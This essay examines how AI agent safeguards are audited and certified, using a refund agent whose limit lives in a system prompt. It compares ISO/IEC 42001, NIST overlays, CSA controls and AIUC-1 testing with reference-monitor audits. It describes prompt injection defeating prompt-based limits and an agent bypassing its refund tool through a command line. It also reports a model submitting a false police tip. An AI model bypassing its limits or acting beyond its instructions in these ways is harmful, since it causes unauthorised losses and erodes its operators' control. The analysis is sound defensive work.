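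Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for using them, to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose behavior is inconsistent with its intended use. A shutdown mechanism can be misplaced just as a refund limit can. An operator who adds "stop issuing refunds" to the system prompt is relying on the model to obey. If the operator instead cancels the agent's credential at the payment service, every refund sent with that credential stops, including those from the command line. A written shutdown procedure could specify either method and look equally good on paper.

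The two frameworks fit together fairly well. A NIST crosswalk matches AI RMF subcategories with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 1.5, which covers monitoring and reviewing the risk management process, with the clauses on repeated risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Speeki's *ISO 42001 as the governance foundation for agentic AI*, a vendor's article, goes further and argues that the standard puts all four AI RMF functions into practice.

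Speeki also gives a good list of what a company that uses agents should include in its management system. The company should record the authority and tool access it grants at each level of autonomy, apply least privilege, and document and test its shutdown procedures. A company that did all this would probably find its misplaced refund limit. But Speeki takes these practices from Berkeley's risk management profile for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify them, so a certificate is not evidence that a company has adopted them.

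Sigman notes that nobody issues an internationally accepted certificate for the AI RMF. A customer who asks a supplier for proof that it follows the framework could therefore receive a spreadsheet with "implemented" beside Measure 2.7 and Manage 2.4, and would have to ask separately what the tests were.

### Scores for the agent and action layers

Darapaneni and colleagues tried to score how far AI rules reach into a system that acts. They divided such a system into eight layers: source data, retrieval, model, output, memory, agent, action and feedback. They then rated six regimes on each layer: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, the AI RMF with its supplement on generative AI, China's rules, US federal and state law, and ISO/IEC 42001. A layer scores 0 if no provision reaches it, 1 if the regime reaches it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty applies,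 and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at that layer.

The six regimes averaged 2.3 for source data, 0.8 for the action layer and only 0.3 for the agent layer. On the agent layer, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 each scored 1 and the other four scored zero. The two management frameworks therefore did slightly better than the legislation on agents, but their scores were still low.

The authors say these numbers reflect their own reading of the texts, and some are open to argument. They give ISO/IEC 42001 its point for the agent layer because, they say, clause 6.1.2 makes "degree of autonomy" a factor in the risk assessment, but the clause does not mention autonomy. The closest wording, "level of automation", is in the guidance on impact assessments and in an annex of possible risk sources, so the connection is weaker than the authors suggest.

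The score of 1 on the action layer may be too low. Clause 8 requires a certified organization to implement whatever controls it has chosen and monitor their effectiveness. A supporter of the standard could call that a general duty and score it 2, which would raise the action layer's average from 0.8 to 1.0. A 3 would not be plausible, because the standard contains no duty aimed at individual actions.

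Darapaneni and colleagues think this gap is structural, since a management system governs an organization's processes, while a check on each action is part of the technical system. Their running example is a tool that reads chest X-rays and, at some Indian clinics, orders follow-up tests without a human. The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help show a distributor that the company is well governed, but it would not show a court whether the tool should have ordered a particular test.

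### What a certificate leaves unmeasured

Hsu and colleagues, who include a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency (a senior US bank regulator), reach a similar conclusion from a banking perspective. They call ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing regime to certifiability for AI, but object that it "makes no claim about the behavior of any particular agent". They also object that the AI RMF contains no metric, threshold or benchmark, so an organization can comply with it and still not know whether its agent is reliable. They add that financial-sector control catalogs cover whether controls exist, but not the live configuration of running systems.

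The gap has mattered more for US banks since April 2026, when federal regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their new model risk guidance and referred banks to their own broader risk management practices. Frameworks like the AI RMF are meant to organize those practices.

Hsu and colleagues propose to fill the gap with a profile of each deployed agent. It would state what the agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls. Every part would have to be testable. For example, the claim about controls would fail if a control appeared in the documents but not in the running configuration. They are promoting their own proposal, which is still a working draft with no results from real banks. They expect tests to find permissions broader than policy allows, but they don't yet know how often.

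They do not want to replace management standards, however. In their example of a bank's payments agent, the governance process sets the rule that the agent may not move money on its own, and software blocks the attempt. This division of labor seems fair, and it gives supporters of management standards much of what they want. Someone has to decide that the refund limit is $100, who may approve more, and what happens when the agent gets a new tool, because no technical test can settle those questions.

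The supporters' claim that the process will also find a misplaced limit is harder to accept, because a risk assessment can only include threats that the people doing it know about. Annex B's examples of AI-specific security threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, all attacks on a model or its training data. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it does not mention prompt injection, the attack most likely to defeat a refund limit in a system prompt. Experienced security engineers would add it without being told, but a small company working through ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time could assess every threat the standard names and still leave the limit in the system prompt.

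## The case for adding agent-specific controls to the lists

A company that works only from ISO/IEC 42001's examples of threats can miss prompt injection. One remedy is to add it to the examples. Supporters of such additions point out that auditors gather evidence for each item on a list and seldom have much time left for other questions. A curious auditor might think to ask whether a refund agent can use a command line, but other auditors will ask too if the question is on the list.

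Each entry also has to specify where the control applies, because a sentence in the system prompt would satisfy an entry such as "limit the agent's refunds". The SOC 2 criteria leave this choice to the company and its auditor, which supporters of better lists think gives them too much discretion.

### Rules older than agents

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compared the risk list of their audit firm, Eticas, with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They found no match for the agent risks in ISO/IEC 42001 and only weak matches in the EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF. Most of the close matches were in documents written for agents since 2025, such as AIUC-1 and a list of the top ten agent risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The binding frameworks all appeared before companies began to use agents widely, or at about the same time. They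 say the gap exists because laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents spread in roughly eighteen months. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be incomplete and needs a supplement.

The dates are hard to dispute, but the matching involves judgment, and it was done by hand by auditors at Eticas, a firm that sells audits. The paper states that everything with direct coverage of agents dates from 2025 or later, yet its comparison table also credits AIR 2024, an academic list from the year before. Darapaneni and colleagues gave ISO/IEC 42001 one point out of three on agents, where Eticas found nothing. A rule can also apply to technology that didn't exist when it was written, as SOC 2's least-privilege criterion applies to an agent's payment credential. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the older rules may apply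 to agents but an auditor following them line by line won't find any mention of agents.

### Catalogs, overlays and assessments

A control catalog is a published list of controls that organizations choose from. The best-known American one is NIST's SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies borrow from. Its entries are deliberately general, and many contain blanks for the organization to fill in. Entry AC-3, on access enforcement, requires a system to enforce whatever access the organization has approved, so it covers a refund limit even though it doesn't mention refunds.

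An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of system. Its writers pick the relevant controls, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. Without inventing a new control, the writers of an overlay for agents could specify in the guidance on AC-3 that the service holding the money must enforce spending limits, and that text in a system prompt does not count as enforcement.

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods that largely match those of SOC 2 auditors: examine (inspection), interview (inquiry) and test. Testing means running the mechanism under chosen conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. For each control, the guide suggests documents to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test, and the assessor selects from these. An assessor can therefore finish a review of the refund limit without sending a refund. An overlay could prevent this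 for agents by specifying the test to run and the routes to try.

### NIST's overlays, and the change from "AI" to "SI"

NIST (2025) announced a plan for such overlays on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper and a Slack channel for comments. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin sent to subscribers, says that workshop feedback led to the plan for "implementation-focused guidelines". The concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), argues that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software" but that organizations can adapt "familiar SP 800-53 controls" to them.

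NIST proposed five overlays, which would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. DHInsights, a health technology publication, gives coding assistants and workplace copilots as examples of single agents. The refund agent would also count as a single agent.

The first overlay to advance was the one for predictive AI, which covers systems such as those that screen résumés. NIST released an annotated outline on January 8, 2026, and took initial comments until February 13, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

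On October 20, 2026, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. An executive order of September 29 had directed federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On the project page, "SI" covers ordinary chatbots and predictive models as well as agents, so the term does not indicate how capable a system is. NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for federal guidance on agents now has to try both terms.

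At the time of the renaming, the page listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases and had no published text for either. This was still true on December 2, 2026, almost sixteen months after the concept paper. The delay supports the complaint that standards are slow, but it also means nobody can yet say whether NIST's overlays would specify for assessors where a safeguard must be placed.

NIST has done other work on agents in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a standards initiative, a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on how agents prove their identity and receive permissions, all from early 2026. NIST staff followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on incidents in November. An overlay could draw on all of this work.

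Other organizations have published guidance sooner. NHIMG's *CIS companion guides bring AI agents and MCP into CIS Controls* reports that the CIS Controls, another widely used catalog, now have guides for agents. It advises companies to inventory and limit every agent credential before giving agents more tools. A framework for bank examiners from the US regulator OCC (2026) includes example controls and a way to sort agents into risk tiers.

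### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, has the most developed catalog of this kind. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, four more objectives than the 2025 version. The matrix includes the alliance's entire existing cloud security catalog and adds a domain on protecting models. Separate guides explain how to implement and audit the controls for each role in the supply chain. The software company that runs the refund agent would be an "application provider".

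A company can use the matrix to join a program called STAR for AI. At Level 1, it assesses itself using a 320-question questionnaire and submits the result to a registry. Level 2 requires a third-party audit. A customer who sees the STAR name should check the level, because at Level 1 the company has judged its own refund limit.

Bregkou presents the matrix as a way to put ISO/IEC 42001 into practice. In the alliance's comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and misses 5, while the AI RMF and its supplement on generative AI miss 110. These counts measure how far the subjects overlap, but one has to read the entries to tell whether two documents would lead an auditor to run the same test.

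### What the entries would accept

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists each control with suggested audit steps. Five of the controls are directly relevant to the refund agent, whose $100 limit is in the system prompt and whose command line can access the payment credential.

| Control | Subject | Could a prompt instruction meet the control's wording? | Would the audit steps expose the command-line route? |
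|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-11 | Security boundaries for agents | Yes | Possibly |
| AIS-13 | Isolated environments for tools and plugins | No | Probably |
| AIS-15 | Separating user input from system instructions | Partly, with the right formatting | No |
| IAM-18 | Limiting agents to the tools they need | Arguably | Possibly, through the credential |
| GRC-15 | Human oversight | Arguably | Unlikely |

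The full text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." A rule in a prompt is a boundary of a sort, so it would satisfy that wording. The audit steps are better, since one has the auditor verify technical enforcement, for example through containers (sealed-off environments for running software) or filters on the agent's requests. The next has the auditor review "prompt hardening", which means wording and arranging a prompt so that it is harder to subvert. Both steps are useful, but the guide lists them side by side, and a company with a carefully hardened prompt and a weak container would have some evidence for each. Even a sound container may not help here, because if the command line, the credential and a connection to the payment service are all inside it, the agent can send a $400 refund without leaving the container.

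Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) has the same mixture. It tells everyone to isolate agents and to test the boundaries with penetration tests. For application providers specifically, it adds only "UI-level guards (prompt filtering, rate limits)" and a reminder that AI components should obey the same boundaries as other services. Guards in the user interface are far from the system that issues a refund.

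AIS-13 is much stronger because it specifies the layer where the safeguard must operate. A company has to run tools and plugins in an isolated environment, which a prompt cannot create. The auditor obtains an inventory of the tools, checks it against design documents for omissions, and inspects a sample for points such as network restrictions and whether secrets are out of reach. An auditor who did this properly would have a good chance of finding the payment credential. However, for much of the testing, the auditor relies on the company's penetration test reports, and SP 800-53A calls reviewing such reports examining. If a report covered only the refund tool, the command line would remain untested.

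AIS-15 requires the company to help the model tell a user's words from the system's instructions, using special markers or structured formats, and the auditor checks that it has done so. Bregkou counts this among seven AI-specific protections that the matrix adds to AIUC-1. It probably does make injection harder, and it doesn't discourage a company from adding a firmer limit elsewhere. Supporters of better lists want entries to specify where a control applies. AIS-15 does, but the layer it specifies cannot guarantee a refund limit, because the model still has to respect the markers.

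None of IAM-18's six audit steps has the auditor compare the tools an agent has with the tools its task requires, though IAM-18 seems the obvious control for catching a command line that a refund agent doesn't need. The steps cover written policies, who may configure the agent, how the company stores its credentials, and whether it keeps logs. The auditor might find the readable file during the step on credentials, but has to go back to AIS-11 for a list of what the agent can call.

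In the steps for GRC-15, an auditor checks whether the company has defined, documented, implemented and monitored human oversight. The auditor could complete them without asking who fills in the field that records an approval.

None of the five controls requires proof that every route to a harmful action passes through the safeguard. The alliance already uses similar language in I&S-06, which covers customers who share one cloud service and includes an audit step to confirm that the separation between them "cannot be bypassed" through the application. SP 800-53 has gone further for years with entry AC-25, which describes an access check that is tamperproof and always invoked, although NIST leaves it out of the standard sets it recommends for federal systems. Adding that language to the entries on agents would be a modest edit.

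A single verb can also affect whether a prompt seems to satisfy a control. Secure Controls Framework's *AI Agent Limitations* (2026) begins "Mechanisms exist to implement limitations for AI agents", which a hurried reader could take to mean that any limitation is enough. The rest of the entry is stricter because it requires the agent to operate with minimal permissions, which a prompt doesn't change. Secure Controls Framework's *AI Agent Data Access Restrictions* (2026) opens the same way but requires that agents "cannot" take in or act on unauthorized data. An engineer could honestly write that a prompt limits an agent, but would find it much harder to write that the prompt makes an action impossible.

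### Instructions and access limits on one list

In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

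The first practice covers technical controls and has ten items. Item 1.1 limits an agent's access to what its task requires. Under item 1.5, the operator restricts the agent's network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations, and sends necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Item 1.3, listed between these two, is to give the agent written instructions about the scope of its task and any restrictions. The agencies do not rank the items, so a reader new to the field could conclude that telling an agent to stay off the network is the same kind of control as blocking its access.

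An agent's instructions need to be written down so that people can identify control incidents, which the agencies define as incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. Unauthorized financial transactions are among the agencies' examples, so a refund that the refund agent sent from the command line on its own initiative could count. A refund that a customer obtained through prompt injection probably would not, because the agencies treat actions that result from such an attack as instructed.

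Two later items make up for much of the missing ranking. Under item 1.8, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. Under item 1.9, they should test the control measures before deployment, with both people and SI systems trying to defeat them. A team that did this would soon learn how well its prompt restrains the agent. The list as a whole is therefore sound, and a team that followed all of it would find a misplaced limit that it could miss by following item 1.3 alone. But a company that reports progress item by item could complete the other nine and postpone the testing.

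### Longer lists and sharper entries

The obvious objection is that adding controls gives companies more items to check off. The AI Controls Matrix already has 247 objectives, and the Secure Controls Framework has 1,534 controls. With lists that long, a company has to divide its attention among the refund limit, background checks, data center policies and many other items, and a busy company will do the least that satisfies each one. Researchers have also found security flaws in organizations that complied fully with a standard, and adding items would not obviously prevent such flaws.

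Galdon Clavell and colleagues share some of this worry. They say that a collection with hundreds of entries overwhelms anyone planning an audit, and that almost all of the 74 or more existing risk taxonomies only name risks. Their own list has 70 active entries, which they split or merge so that one test method fits each. A typical audit covers ten to thirty of them.

Supporters of better lists can reply that the problem is vague entries, because compliance with a precise entry is harder to fake. Nearly any company can produce evidence that "security boundaries" exist. If the entry requires the payment service to reject a $101 refund sent with the agent's credential, the company has to show the rejection, and a company without a working limit could pass only by lying.

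An entry has to specify the test as well as the layer. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with leaks of personal data, a risk that appears in seven of the outside frameworks they mapped. They used published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4. When researchers put email addresses into the model's context and then asked for them, the model disclosed them in 0% of trials. The rate rose to 51% when the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and to 84% with three. Eticas grades on the worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade. If an entry said only "prevent leaks of personal data", a company could truthfully have reported the 0%. The model is old, but an entry that vague would cause the same problem with a new one.

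This reply is convincing about wording, and it suggests that rewriting IAM-18's audit steps would improve the matrix more than adding another four objectives. It is less convincing about enforcement. The demanding parts of the alliance's catalog are mostly in the audit steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025), a review draft, calls those steps "not exhaustive or prescriptive", and the 2026 version tells auditors to adapt them using professional judgment. An auditor under pressure to keep the price down can therefore audit against only the five words of AIS-11.

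Precise entries can also be too narrow. An entry that names the payment service won't cover gift cards, and no catalog writer can know every way each company's agent might give away money. Blanks like those in SP 800-53 would partly solve this problem. An overlay could specify the kind of layer and the test, and let each company fill in the amount and the list of routes. The auditor would then have to check whether the company had left a route off its list.

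## The case for certifying agents by adversarial testing

A tester can try to get $400 out of the refund agent without the company's list of routes. The tester makes the request in every way they can think of, then checks whether the money left the account. If thousands of attempts fail, supporters of this approach would say the refund limit works, whether a prompt, a line of code or the payment service enforces it. Crash testers likewise measure what happens to the dummy and leave the design of the car to the manufacturer.

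Adversarial testing avoids several problems with checking controls one by one. Nobody has to decide whether a sentence in a system prompt counts as a "security boundary", or whether a company worded its control strictly enough. If the agent still follows the sentence after thousands of hostile requests, the company can keep it. Testers might find gaps in code checks that no engineer noticed. The retailer also gets evidence on whether money goes out without approval, which is what it cares about.

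Most of the people who make this case in public have a stake in it. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the AIUC-1 standard, praises its "testable requirements". Recraft, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says the process evaluates how AI systems behave in real conditions instead of just reviewing policy documents. Their argument could still be right, and AIUC-1 is specific enough that the argument can be checked against it.

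### Domains, evidence and certificates

AIUC, the startup behind the joint offering with the AICPA, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements as of July 15, 2026. There are 51 active ones, in six domains:

- **Data and privacy:** for example, keeping one customer's data away from another.
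- **Security:** resisting adversarial inputs and keeping agents within their authorized privileges.
- **Safety:** preventing harmful or out-of-scope outputs.
- **Reliability:** preventing hallucinations and unsafe tool calls.
- **Accountability:** logs, plans for failures and named people who approve changes.
- **Society:** preventing misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

Companies applying for certification submit policies, technical evidence such as configurations and logs, and reports from outside testers, in a mix that varies by requirement. For the requirement on misuse in cyberattacks, the core evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer, so a company can meet it without any new test of its agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains,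 where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them, and test the agent against adversarial scenarios. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an "Operational Controls Audit" for the same certificate, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4. According to Sensiba, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then considers all the material and issues the certificate itself.

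The certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if testing takes place at least every three months (Fin, *AIUC-1 Certification*). AIUC also updates the standard each quarter. Besides Recraft, certified companies include BlackLine, which sells financial operations software (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* includes an AIUC-1 entry for a sales-coaching platform.

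### The requirement on tool calls

Requirement D003 fits the refund agent best. It calls for safeguards "to prevent tool calls in AI systems from executing unauthorized actions". Its core controls are to restrict calls to approved functions, check their parameters before execution, enforce transaction caps and log every call. A sentence in the system prompt might satisfy the requirement's general wording, but it could hardly count as the parameter check, which happens after the model issues the refund call and before the tool runs.

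The placement of safeguards therefore matters more under AIUC-1 than in the pure argument from behavior. AIUC uses an unauthorized refund as an example. The company would show how it authorizes and validates tool calls, what its transaction limits are, and what its call records contain. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a company with a refund rule like this one would have to choose to include it.

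The test falls under a separate requirement, D004. Outside experts must evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In AIUC's example, they attempt unauthorized actions, restricted data access and decisions beyond the agent's scope. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, describes the typical evidence of compliance as a report on the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of any fixes.

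The command line is harder to catch by reviewing documents. Under requirement B006, companies restrict an agent to approved services, for instance with network rules. The payment service would be on the approved list because the refund tool needs it, so an agent that runs commands from the same environment could still reach the service. Sandboxes that restrict an agent's access to credentials are supplemental. A test could still expose this route, but testers who only chat with the agent as customers may never learn that it has a command line.

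### Who runs the tests and who pays for mistakes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Zeltser relays Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

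AIUC's staff help a company close its gaps and then test the result. This adds to the concern, because people who have spent weeks preparing a client have some reason to hope it passes. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but its auditors don't run the adversarial tests.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the company's latest funding, sums up the hopeful view as "The premium becomes the audit." This incentive does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors each time a highly rated bond failed.

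Neely also advises executives to ask what the insurer excluded. Exclusions limit the reply because AIUC loses money only on losses covered by policies that certified companies have bought. If a policy excluded refunds that customers obtained by lying, the only harm to AIUC from a weak refund limit would be some damage to its reputation. An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by raising the premium, which protects the insurer but not a retailer that saw only the certificate. The incentive should work best for large losses that the policy clearly covers and that show up soon after certification.

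To its credit, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and tells regulators that certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgment. It also warns that reliance on a few testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if one company's scenarios all omit a particular trick, every agent that passed them could be vulnerable to it.

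### Zero failures in 5,000 trials

Suppose testers make 5,000 requests for refunds above $100 without approval, and the agent pays none of them. The true failure rate might still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If the agent fails each request with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

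(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.06%.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above the bound, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. At the bound, the agent would wrongly pay about 6 in every 10,000 over-limit requests.

This is strong evidence by the standards of auditing. A sample of 25 requests would almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests, but 5,000 trials would miss it only 0.7% of the time. A manager at the retailer can also compare the cost of rebuilding the agent with the $2,400 cost of six wrongful $400 refunds.

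All 5,000 trials have to be about refunds, though. Schellman says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, but these have to cover hallucinations, data leaks and harmful outputs as well as tool calls. If only 200 of the 5,000 concerned refunds, the upper bound would be 3/200, or 1.5%, which allows up to 150 wrongful refunds in 10,000 requests.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers often produce many prompts by varying a smaller number of ideas. If the 5,000 prompts were 100 versions each of 50 ideas, and the model responded the same way to every version of an idea, the testers would have learned about as much as from 50 trials. The upper bound would then be about 6%, a hundred times the bound for 5,000 independent trials.

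### Attackers who adapt and agents that change

The calculation also assumes that the test requests are representative of those the agent will receive. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by repeating whatever wording works and dropping the rest. A wording that appears once in a million ordinary requests would almost certainly be absent from the test, but if it works, it could soon account for most of the over-limit requests the agent receives.

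Persistence helps attackers too. Even if each attempt had only a 0.06% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one refund. Limiting how often a customer can try helps, and AIUC-1 includes a provision for rate limits on autonomous tool use.

Supporters can answer that good testers don't pick requests at random either. They look for the agent's weakest point, and Schellman says AIUC's scenarios come from real incidents. Five thousand failed attempts by skilled attackers are more reassuring than 5,000 refusals of ordinary customers. But the 0.06% then describes how often the agent gives in to that team using those methods, not how many wrongful refunds the retailer will pay. The test is valuable evidence of how hard the agent is to fool, but it doesn't provide a reliable percentage.

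The agent can also change between tests. If it gained a gift-card tool, an outside tester on a quarterly schedule would test the tool within three months. Until then, the earlier trials would not cover gift cards, no matter how many were run.

AIUC acknowledges this problem in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, which lists new models, prompts, tools, credentials and transaction limits among the changes that should trigger a targeted reassessment. Its standard is looser. Requirement E004 has a company document which changes need formal approval. The suggested changes include a different model, material changes to the prompt and added or removed guardrails, but not new tools. They also include changes that shift performance on evaluations by 10%, which is far too coarse for a refund limit. If the agent's wrongful refunds rose from none to 1 in 100 requests, it would pay 100 of them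 in 10,000 requests without crossing that threshold.

When a change does need approval, the company tests the agent internally before deployment. That is sensible, but between quarterly tests the retailer has to rely on the company's own assurances, which the outside tests were meant to replace. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask what has changed since then.

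### What stopped the refund

Even a perfectly representative test leaves open why no money went out. Each of the explanations below would count as a pass.

| What stopped the $400 refund | What full records would show | After a change of model or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | No attempt to send a refund | The company has to test again |
| The refund tool rejected the amount | A call for $400 and an error from the tool | The limit still holds for refunds through that tool |
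| The payment service refused | A refund order and a refusal from the service | The limit still holds for that credential |
| The human approver said no | An approval request and a rejection | It depends on how well the approver can check what the agent submits |

Two companies could therefore get the same score for very different reasons. At the first, the model declines all 5,000 requests, but no other safeguard would block a refund if the model approved it. At the second, the model declines 4,900 and the payment service refuses the other 100. The second company's money is safer even though its model is easier to fool. Suppose both companies switch to a new model that approves 2% of the same requests. The second company's payment service again blocks 100 refunds, while the first company pays out 100 refunds of $400, or $40,000.

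A supporter of testing would say that the first company should have repeated the test before it switched, and that doing so would have exposed the problem. This is a good reply, especially since software can run much of the test. But it means the first company's evidence is no longer valid once its model or prompt changes. The second company would also want to test again, but until then it could count on the payment service to refuse single refunds above the limit.

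An incident at Anthropic shows how an outcome can hide which safeguard worked. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. A tester who checked only whether false information reached a detective would have recorded a pass, even though a spam filter that Anthropic did not control had stopped the tip.

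Good records can distinguish these cases. The tool-call logs that AIUC-1 requires should show whether the model ever asked for the $400. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC also recommends recording the results of each call, the permissions the agent used and the outcome of every policy check. But in the standard, logging the full chain of tool results and approvals is supplemental, so a company can hold the certificate without it. Testers could also switch off one safeguard at a time to see what the others stop. Without such tests, a buyer can still ask how many of the attempts the model declined and which component stopped the rest.

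## The case for auditing where a safeguard takes effect

If a tester deletes the $100 rule from the refund agent's prompt and asks for a $400 refund, and the payment service still refuses, the company knows that its limit does not depend on the model. The company couldn't learn this from thousands of failed attempts to fool the model. Some people therefore want auditors to start from the enforcement point, the component that can allow or block the payment, and look for any way the agent could make a payment that bypasses it.

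Under SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can already ask where a safeguard takes effect, but neither requires it. Supporters of placement audits would require it, and they can build on an old and fairly precise idea.

### Three conditions from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share computers. It commissioned a panel of experts to plan the necessary research. The resulting report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), found that commercial systems offered no adequate defense against a malicious user with a legitimate account.

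Anderson proposed building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does this must run on every attempt, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson argued that there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in every case.

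Each condition gives an auditor a question about the refund agent:

- Does every way the agent can send money pass through the check?
- Can the agent, or a customer talking to it, change the check, the $100 limit or the record of an approval?
- Can someone read and test the whole of the check?

A rule in the system prompt is a weak safeguard for three reasons. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule before it acts, and a customer may be able to talk the model out of it. The rule is also hard to verify, because although it takes seconds to read, a language model has to enforce it, and nobody can test a language model completely. A numerical comparison at the payment service does much better on these points, although outsiders may not be able to read the code.

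Anderson found that a Honeywell computer also failed on every count. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was not a reliable check either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze, and testers had broken into it several times. The refund agent has a similar flaw if the refund tool checks the amount but the command line does not.

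Anderson wrote that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions. A forgotten script that holds an unlimited payments key is therefore part of the refund limit, even if no system diagram shows it. Anderson also thought that computers of the time could support a fairly secure query system, as long as its builders were trustworthy and its users could do nothing else with the machine. The problem arose when users could write their own programs. An agent that has only a refund tool resembles a user of the query system, but giving it a command line lets it write programs too.

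Anderson had little faith in break-in tests as proof of security. When testers fail to get in, his report says, "the security state of the system is unknown". This seems too harsh for a refund agent, because 5,000 failed attempts are some evidence of how hard the model is to fool, although they are no evidence about a route the testers never tried.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense later turned these conditions into grades. Its 1983 evaluation criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, sorted operating systems into classes from D, the lowest, up to A1. A system in the relatively low class C2 had to let users control access to their files and keep audit records. At B3, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the protected core had to satisfy the reference monitor requirements. The vendor also had to explain in writing why nobody could tamper with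 the core or bypass it, and evaluators studied the source code and attacked the system.

These evaluations took a long time. For the B classes, the Orange Book's guidelines called for two to four months of testing by a team of at least three, who had to devise at least 15 attacks of their own. Testing was only part of the process. Work on Blacker, a set of network security devices, started in 1984, and it received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

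Digital Equipment conceived a high-security system for its VAX machines in 1981 but did not begin full field tests until late 1989, by which time customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that the company canceled the evaluation in 1990 because too few people wanted the product. Lipner, who had served on the 1972 panel, also describes long arguments between vendors and evaluators over what the criteria meant. Vendors hired people to write design documents "to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide developers".

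Even the government accepted less than the reference monitor. It required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Only nine of the 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998 that Lipner tabulates were at B3 or A1.

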